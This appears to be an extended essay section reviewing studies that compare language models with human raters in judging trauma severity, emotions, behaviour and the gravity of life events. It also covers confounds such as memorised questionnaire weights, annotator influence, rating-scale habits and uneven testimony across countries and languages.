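Two studies from 2026 compare newer models with people describing their own hard experiences. One of them, *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation*, used interviews with people who had responded to the attack on the World Trade Center. The two expert readers knew this when they read the transcripts, and their estimates correlated at 0.44 with the responders' own symptom scores. Estimates from Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta, correlated at 0.53, and those from GPT-5 at 0.59.

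GPT-5 therefore came closer to the responders' own scores than trained people who read the same words. This is evidence that a judge can read such accounts well without having lived a human life. But the study can't show whether experience of trauma would have helped the human readers, because there were only two of them. It also measured the severity of people's symptoms, which is different from the gravity of what happened to them. Two people can respond to the same disaster, and only one may still have nightmares years later.

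The study also shows that a model's level can easily change without much change in how well it tells people apart. When the researchers gave Llama the distribution of the responders' symptom scores, which contained no information about any individual's suffering, its average error fell from 11.0 points to 7.8. Its correlation with the responders' scores barely changed, from 0.443 to 0.452. Researchers who measure excess distance should therefore give models and human raters the same information about how people normally use the scale. Otherwise, they may mistake unfamiliarity with the scale for a failure to understand the event.

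When GPT-5's rating differs from a responder's own, the model isn't always wrong. Among responders with the same symptom score, those GPT-5 rated as worse off tended to report slightly more severe symptoms at their next visit. The link was weak (a partial correlation of 0.13), but it suggests that the interviews contained some information the responders' own scores missed.

The second study comes closer to measuring gravity because it asked people how hard a major change in their lives had been. In *Use of a Large Language Model to Reveal Narrative Architectures* (Bonanno, 2026), 106 American veterans described their return to civilian life for several minutes and then rated how difficult or demanding it had been. Ten experts who had worked with veterans agreed on a definition of transition stress and a five-point scale, and rated 20 of the transcripts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash received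 the same definition and scale. The paper's listed affiliations include Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini.

Gemini's ratings of the 20 transcripts correlated at 0.955 with the average ratings of the ten experts. Pairs of experts correlated at 0.83 on average, so a single expert should correlate at about 0.90 with the average of the other nine. Gemini was therefore at least as close to the experts' average as a typical expert, though 20 transcripts are too few to tell whether it was closer.

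Gemini's correlation with the veterans' own ratings of difficulty was lower, at 0.70. That figure matters more for judging gravity, but Bonanno doesn't report the same correlation for the experts. If it was 0.60, Gemini matched the veterans' ratings better than informed outsiders did, but if it was 0.80, Gemini matched them less well. Without the experts' correlation, nobody can calculate the excess distance, even though the study had ratings from veterans, outsiders and a model.

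Gemini's ratings correlated with the veterans' symptoms of post-traumatic stress at 0.40, almost the same as the veterans' own ratings of difficulty did (0.41). In Rubin and Feeling's study, by contrast, outsiders' ratings correlated below 0.5 with the students' own ratings and had almost no correlation with the students' symptoms.

Differences in the material probably explain much of the contrast. Rubin and Feeling's raters saw a short description of an event. The veterans spent minutes answering a question about what had been especially difficult and what had been rewarding, and many of them must therefore have said outright how bad their experiences were. Gemini may have done well mainly by recognising these statements. This is a legitimate use of testimony, but it doesn't show that a model could judge the difficulty from the facts alone, such as a medical discharge followed by a divorce.

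### Judging feelings from speech

A human comparison group is just as useful in research on speech. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on listeners' judgments of how podcast speakers felt, then tested whether the models could predict other speakers' reports of their own feelings. They measured agreement with a coefficient that is 1 for a perfect match and, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls when ratings are consistently too high or too low.

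For people speaking spontaneously, the best of these models scored only 0.32 for agreement with the speakers' own ratings of how negative or positive they felt, and none scored far above zero for how calm or excited they felt. Human listeners rating the same speakers did hardly any better, scoring 0.35 for negative or positive feeling and slightly below zero for excitement. The models' poor results therefore don't show a failure to understand people that is specific to machines.

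The listeners did much better with acted conversations, reaching 0.78 for negative or positive feeling and 0.56 for excitement. The actors rated their feelings after watching recordings of themselves, while the spontaneous speakers had rated how they felt at the time. El-Tawil and colleagues think this difference probably explains the better agreement. Someone who watches a recording of herself is partly in the position of an outside observer. A widow looking back after ten years may also agree with her friends about the loss more than she did in the first week, even if her friends understand it no better than they did then.

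The models also predicted negative or positive feeling much better, at about 0.6 to 0.8, when the topic seemed to matter a great deal to the speaker. That would be encouraging for judgments of grave events, which nearly always matter to the people they happen to. However, the researchers used a language model to identify the passages that mattered to the speaker, and checked only a tenth of its labels for obvious errors. Passages that matter may also involve stronger feelings, which are easier to identify as good or bad.

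### Predicting what other people will do

People may misjudge others because they have to imagine being in their place, which would limit models too. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (Albers, de Groot and colleagues, 2025) tested predictions about people using four digital health programs, three for quitting smoking and one for mental well-being. Human raters and five openly available models read about an imaginary user, such as someone who thinks quitting is important but has little confidence. They then predicted, for example, how much effort the user would put into a suggested activity or whether the user would complete it.

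Albers and colleagues compared these predictions with data from people who had used the programs. The best models generally did about as well as the human raters, though on two of the programs no model matched the raters at predicting how a user's state would change. Neither the raters' nor the models' predictions were close to the real data. Between 40 and 200 real observations of each suggested activity were enough to give more accurate estimates than any model or the raters did.

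Many of the human raters were students, and Albers and colleagues didn't select raters for having tried to quit smoking. Some raters said afterwards that they would have needed to know more about the person. Albers and colleagues conclude that the remaining errors come from the difference between imagining behaviour and actually behaving, rather than from a weakness specific to models.

People can misjudge how much effort others will put into quitting smoking and still correctly judge the gravity of their situation. But the human raters made similar errors even though they had bodies, habits and their own experience of failed resolutions, so never having smoked doesn't by itself explain the models' errors.

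### The comparison still missing for grave events

None of these studies directly compares a model's judgment of bereavement, war or serious illness with the judgments of raters grouped by whether they had lived through such an event. Bonanno's study comes closest to measuring gravity, but it doesn't compare the outsiders with the veterans. Crowd-enVENT makes a similar comparison, but for appraisals of mostly everyday events. The other studies measure symptoms, emotions or behaviour.

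Researchers could make a first attempt with existing data. Crowd-enVENT is public and records which readers reported a similar experience. Tak and Gratch pooled all the readers, as did Ruder and colleagues, but a new analysis could separate the readers by experience, select the accounts of illnesses and deaths, and add a current model. The sample would be small, because the researchers who built the dataset steered many writers away from those subjects.

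Research on illness may allow a better comparison. In the thyroid cancer study, survivors and members of the public valued the same descriptions of life with the disease. If researchers gave a model those descriptions and the same time trade-off questions, they could calculate its excess distance directly. The survivors would be an imperfect standard, since they hadn't lived through every situation described, but the members of the public would be a much closer control group than readers who hadn't been sorted by experience.

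## What else could make a model agree with people who never lived the event?

Suppose a model rates the gravity of widowhood almost exactly as people who have never lost a spouse do. Both may have learned from testimony how grave the loss is. But the model differs from these people in what it has read, how its developer trained it and how it uses a rating scale. Any of these differences could produce the match, and if some of them did, the match would not be evidence that testimony is enough to judge the loss.

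### Recalling the published weights

Websites reproduce all 43 of Holmes and Rahe's weights from 1967. One example is the American Institute of Stress's *Holmes-Rahe Life Stress Inventory*, a self-test that gives visitors a total for the events they experienced in the past year. A model that rates the death of a spouse at 100 may just be repeating the published number.

Models do memorize parts of other questionnaires. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four popular questionnaires about personality, values and morals. When the researchers hid the key word of a question, the models supplied it 39 percent of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79 percent of the time. The models also matched questions to the traits they measure almost perfectly, but this is weaker evidence of memorization, because anyone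 can guess that a question about being talkative measures extraversion.

*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to using models to rate words, recommends checking models against ratings unlikely to be in their training text, ideally ones the researchers collected themselves. Such a check isn't enough for life events, because the British raters of 2021 mostly kept Holmes and Rahe's order. A model that only recalled the old weights would therefore agree well with new raters about the order.

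Events whose ratings have changed are more revealing. Divorce scored 43 points higher than foreclosure in 1967 (73 against 30), but only 5.5 points higher among the British raters (67.9 against 62.4). A model that puts divorce far above foreclosure when asked about Britain today may be relying on the old list. But the British ratings are now published too, so a newer model could have memorised both sets.

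Another option is to reword the events. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) uses paraphrased questions to check whether a model understands them or only recalls its training data. But a model can easily recognise "your wife has died" as the first item on the famous list, so it would be better to write events that are on no list, such as the departure of the only neighbour who could calm a disabled child.

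Researchers can also use cases in which a familiar event has the opposite of its expected effect. For example, a divorce may free a woman from a violent husband, and a promotion may keep a man abroad during his daughter's last months. A model that relies on remembered weights will rate the divorce as graver. Researchers should also ask people who never lived through either event to rate these cases, because they too may judge by the label.

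If the match disappears on such cases, it never supported the argument from testimony, because the model would only be reproducing the published weights. Those weights came from people most of whom had presumably not lived through the gravest events themselves.

But a match on the new cases would be hard to explain by recall. Models also don't match people's ratings automatically. In *To Words and Beyond* (2026), models rated how memorable words and sentences are, and their ratings didn't correlate with human data until the researchers trained the models on examples.

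### Reading more accounts than anyone could

A woman who has never been widowed may have heard at length from three or four widows, while a model may have trained on thousands of accounts. If the two judge widowhood equally well, the model has used far more testimony to do so, which makes matching one such person a low standard.

The benefit of extra accounts shrinks quickly, though. Suppose widows' own ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each account conveys its author's rating accurately. The average of four randomly chosen accounts will typically be about 10 points off the average for all widows, and the average of 400 will be about 1 point off. Another 40,000 accounts can reduce the error by at most about a point. By then, most of the remaining error comes from who writes and what they leave out, which more accounts of the same kind can't correct.

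The study of World Trade Center responders partly controlled for the amount of testimony, since GPT-5 and the two experts read the same transcripts. GPT-5 can't have done better because it had more to read about those responders, but other writing about trauma in its training data may have helped. A model may not need that much training data to do as well as the experts, though. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation*, the scores from RoBERTa, a far smaller model trained on scored examples, correlated with the responders' own scores about as well as the experts' did.

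Researchers could test the effect of the number of accounts directly by randomly assigning people who have never been widowed to read none, ten or a hundred before they rate widowhood. If people who read more come closer to widows' ratings, the amount of testimony probably explains part of the model's success. Researchers could also choose events with few accounts, such as a rare disease or a disaster after the model's training data ends. A model that depends on having many accounts should do worse on these, while people can still extrapolate from related experience.

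This explanation is consistent with the argument from testimony, since reading thousands of accounts is still learning from testimony, but it narrows the conclusion. A match would show that testimony, in quantities no person could read, can be enough to judge an event's gravity, but not that someone with no related experience could do so with an ordinary amount.

### Learning from the people who grade answers

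Developers also train models using human annotators' rankings of the models' answers. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a second model, called a reward model, learns from thousands of these rankings which answers people prefer. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the annotators are typically crowdworkers, and the reward model applies their judgments to far more answers than they could read.

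Most of these workers have presumably never lost a spouse. If they prefer answers that treat widowhood as they imagine it, the model may learn their view. It would then agree with people who never lived through the loss, because such people trained it.

It is uncertain how much the annotators' own experience matters. In *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026), 104 people rated how harmful ambiguous posts about immigration, religion and gender were. Half had relevant experience, such as having migrated. Those with experience felt the posts were more relevant to their own lives than the other participants did, but the two groups' harm ratings did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.61).

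Some participants first had a short conversation with a chatbot about their own experience. Their harm ratings averaged 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78 for those who went straight to the task. Perhaps annotators with relevant experience don't use much of it unless the task prompts them to. But the conversation may also have led participants to think the researchers expected them to find harm. The study was too small to establish that the two groups agree, and its participants rated the harm in posts, which is different from the gravity of an event.

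A more direct test compares a model before and after this training. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with openly available models in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, using behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants. In almost every comparison, the version with only pretraining predicted people's responses better than the post-trained version. The difference was small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, but it grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models.

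So the later training generally made models' answers less like people's, which counts against the idea that this training makes them agree with people. But Binz and colleagues didn't look at gravity separately, and training can pass on human judgments when developers aim for that. In a study described in the guide to word ratings, researchers trained a model on 2,000 human estimates of the age at which people learn Spanish words. The model's estimates then agreed with people's about as well as people's agreed with one another, even for words outside the training set.

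The effect may also differ between a model's writing and reading. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) compares small models with and without the later training. The training made emotions more distinct inside two Llama models while they wrote, but not inside a Mistral model. It barely changed how the models represented emotions in text they read. A model could therefore learn from annotators to sound more sympathetic about a loss without changing how grave it rates the loss.

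Researchers could test this for gravity by having a model rate the same events after pretraining and again after its later training. A model with only pretraining may treat a question as text to continue, so both versions should get a partly completed questionnaire to finish. If the earlier version already matches people who never lived through the events, the annotators aren't needed to explain the match. If only the finished version matches them, the annotators may be the cause, but so may other parts of the later training, such as the example answers that models learn to imitate. Researchers could isolate the annotators' effect by training two copies of a model that differ only in whether widowed or never-widowed people ranked the answers.

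If the match does come from the annotators, it partly undermines the argument, because it would not show that testimony alone is enough. An annotator who learned about widowhood from her aunt passes on the aunt's testimony secondhand, but she also draws on her own smaller losses, so the model may benefit from related experience that it never had. Pretraining has the same problem, because people who never lost a spouse wrote much of that text too. Comparing the two versions can't remove their influence.

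### Habits of rating

A model can also match the wrong group because of how it uses the rating scale. Suppose widows rate widowhood at 80 and people who have never lost a spouse rate it at 70. A model that would otherwise agree with the widows but rates everything 10 points too low will answer 70, so it will seem to judge widowhood like someone who has not been through it.

Lin's October 2026 study of depression ratings shows how strong such habits can be. Across 880 automated raters, the choice of model explained almost three times as much of the variation in scores as stable differences between participants did. In 86 new interviews, it explained twice as much, 26.2 percent against 13.0 percent.

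Two of the models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, were almost equally good at ranking participants by depression. But in a group of 100 people, 30 of whom scored above the depression threshold on a self-report questionnaire, one model would flag 24 and the other 80. Lin also reversed the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all". For the typical model, this changed the share of people flagged by 21 percentage points on the same interviews.

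The models were small by current standards. No clinicians rated the transcripts, so the study can't show whether people would have been more consistent. Human raters have habits too, and Lin cites a 1971 study in which American and British psychiatrists disagreed about the same filmed interviews.

Larger and newer models also have rating habits. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer ten questions about how hateful social media comments were. People had already answered the same questions. To separate the comment from the rater, Sachdeva and Boudol used a Rasch model, a statistical model in which

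log(*p*ₖ / *p*ₖ₋₁) = *θ* − *δ* − *α* − *τ*ₖ

The left side compares the probability of one answer with that of the next milder answer. On the right, *θ* is how hateful the comment is, and *δ* is how hateful a comment has to be to score highly on the question. *δ* is higher for a question about genocide than for one about disrespect. *α* is the rater's reluctance to give high answers, and *τ*ₖ is how hard it is to move up to that answer. For life events, *θ* would be an event's gravity, and *α* would be a rater's habit of rating everything high or low.

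All nine models gave high answers more readily than the median person. A scale built only from the models' answers still ranked the comments much as the human scale did (a correlation of 0.92). But the models generally gave high answers less readily than expected on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. If they judge life events the same way, a correction based on mild events could be wrong for the gravest ones.

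Reversing the order of the questions significantly changed the ratings of only the four least capable models. For one of them, GPT-OSS 120B, the reversal almost halved the odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring answers.

Researchers can detect a model's rating habits by asking it to rate ordinary events, as they can with raters from different countries. In the invented example, the model would also rate moving house 10 points too low. Researchers can also reverse the scale so that 0 is the gravest rating, and change the order of the questions. If they find a steady difference of 10 points and correct for it, the model's rating of widowhood rises to 80 and matches the widows' rating.

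Corrections of this kind can help considerably. When Lin used the questionnaire scores of 40 participants to reset each rater's threshold, the share of correct decisions about the other participants rose from 61 to 75 percent, and disagreement between pairs of raters fell from 40 to 20 percent. The remaining disagreement was mostly about which people were more depressed, which resetting a threshold can't fix. A few dozen widowed people could provide the same kind of correction for a model's judgments of gravity, as long as researchers test the model against different widowed people.

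A match that comes from a rating habit doesn't come from learning from testimony, so it doesn't support the argument. It isn't evidence against the argument either, because the habit may keep a good judgment from showing in the ratings.

### Wars that few survivors wrote about

Testimony is also much scarcer for some countries and languages than for others. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) had four models predict the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries from facts such as their income, health and employment. The predictions were off by an average of 1.57 to 1.80 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.37 for a standard statistical method fitted to the survey. The models generally made larger errors for poorer countries and countries where fewer people use the internet.

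The models also made countries look too similar. Among people with similar incomes, health and other circumstances, average satisfaction differed between countries by as much as 3.1 points, but the models' predictions mostly differed by no more than 1 point. Poorer countries differ in many ways besides how much their people write online, so this pattern alone doesn't show that missing text is the cause. But giving a model research findings from underrepresented countries substantially reduced its errors, which suggests missing information is part of the cause.

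All four models overstated how much poor health and unemployment lower people's satisfaction. Healthy people tend to make a similar mistake about physical illness. A model could therefore agree with healthy people about an illness because both overestimate its effects.

Coverage of wars is even more uneven. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, counted English-language news articles about conflict in 22 countries. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per violent event or protest, while Israel had 63.9. Nemkova then asked two older models whether deaths in a country would rise sharply over the next month. For the seven countries with the least coverage, Llama 3.3 70B predicted a sharp rise in all 210 cases, but only 53 had one. For the four countries with the most coverage, GPT-4o predicted no sharp rise in any of the 120 cases, but five had one.

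The models had only the country's name and the dates, so it isn't surprising that they gave the same answer each time. But when Nemkova added recent event counts, their predictions got worse for countries with little coverage. A model that treats every month of a neglected war as equally terrible might also fail to distinguish a family that fled early from one that lived through a siege, though forecasting deaths is a different task from judging gravity, and news articles are not survivors' accounts.

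The language of the question can matter too. Kazenwadel and Steinert (2023), in *How User Language Affects Conflict Fatality Estimates in ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular airstrikes. Its estimates were about 27 percent lower in the attacker's language than in the targeted group's language. According to Swissinfo, ChatGPT was also more likely to deny that a strike had happened when asked in the attacker's language.

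Current models still give different answers in different languages. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate 20 statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. On a scale from −100 (entirely pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (entirely pro-Russian), the average was −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. The statements concerned matters such as responsibility and sanctions, so the study doesn't show that ratings of gravity shift in the same way. But researchers who question a model only in English could miss such shifts.

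Researchers could test whether missing testimony causes a model's errors by choosing two wars with similar death tolls and lengths but very different amounts of survivor writing. They would compare the model's ratings with those of survivors from each war, asking in both English and the survivors' language. They could then give the model translated accounts from the less documented war. If its ratings moved closer to those of survivors who hadn't written the accounts, the model was able to use testimony but had lacked it.

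Such a result would support the idea that models learn to judge an event's gravity from testimony, because their judgments would be worse where they have less testimony and would improve once they get more. It would also limit the argument to events that people have written about. Agreement between a model and outsiders means least for poorly documented wars, because the model and a person in a distant country may both rely on the same few news reports.
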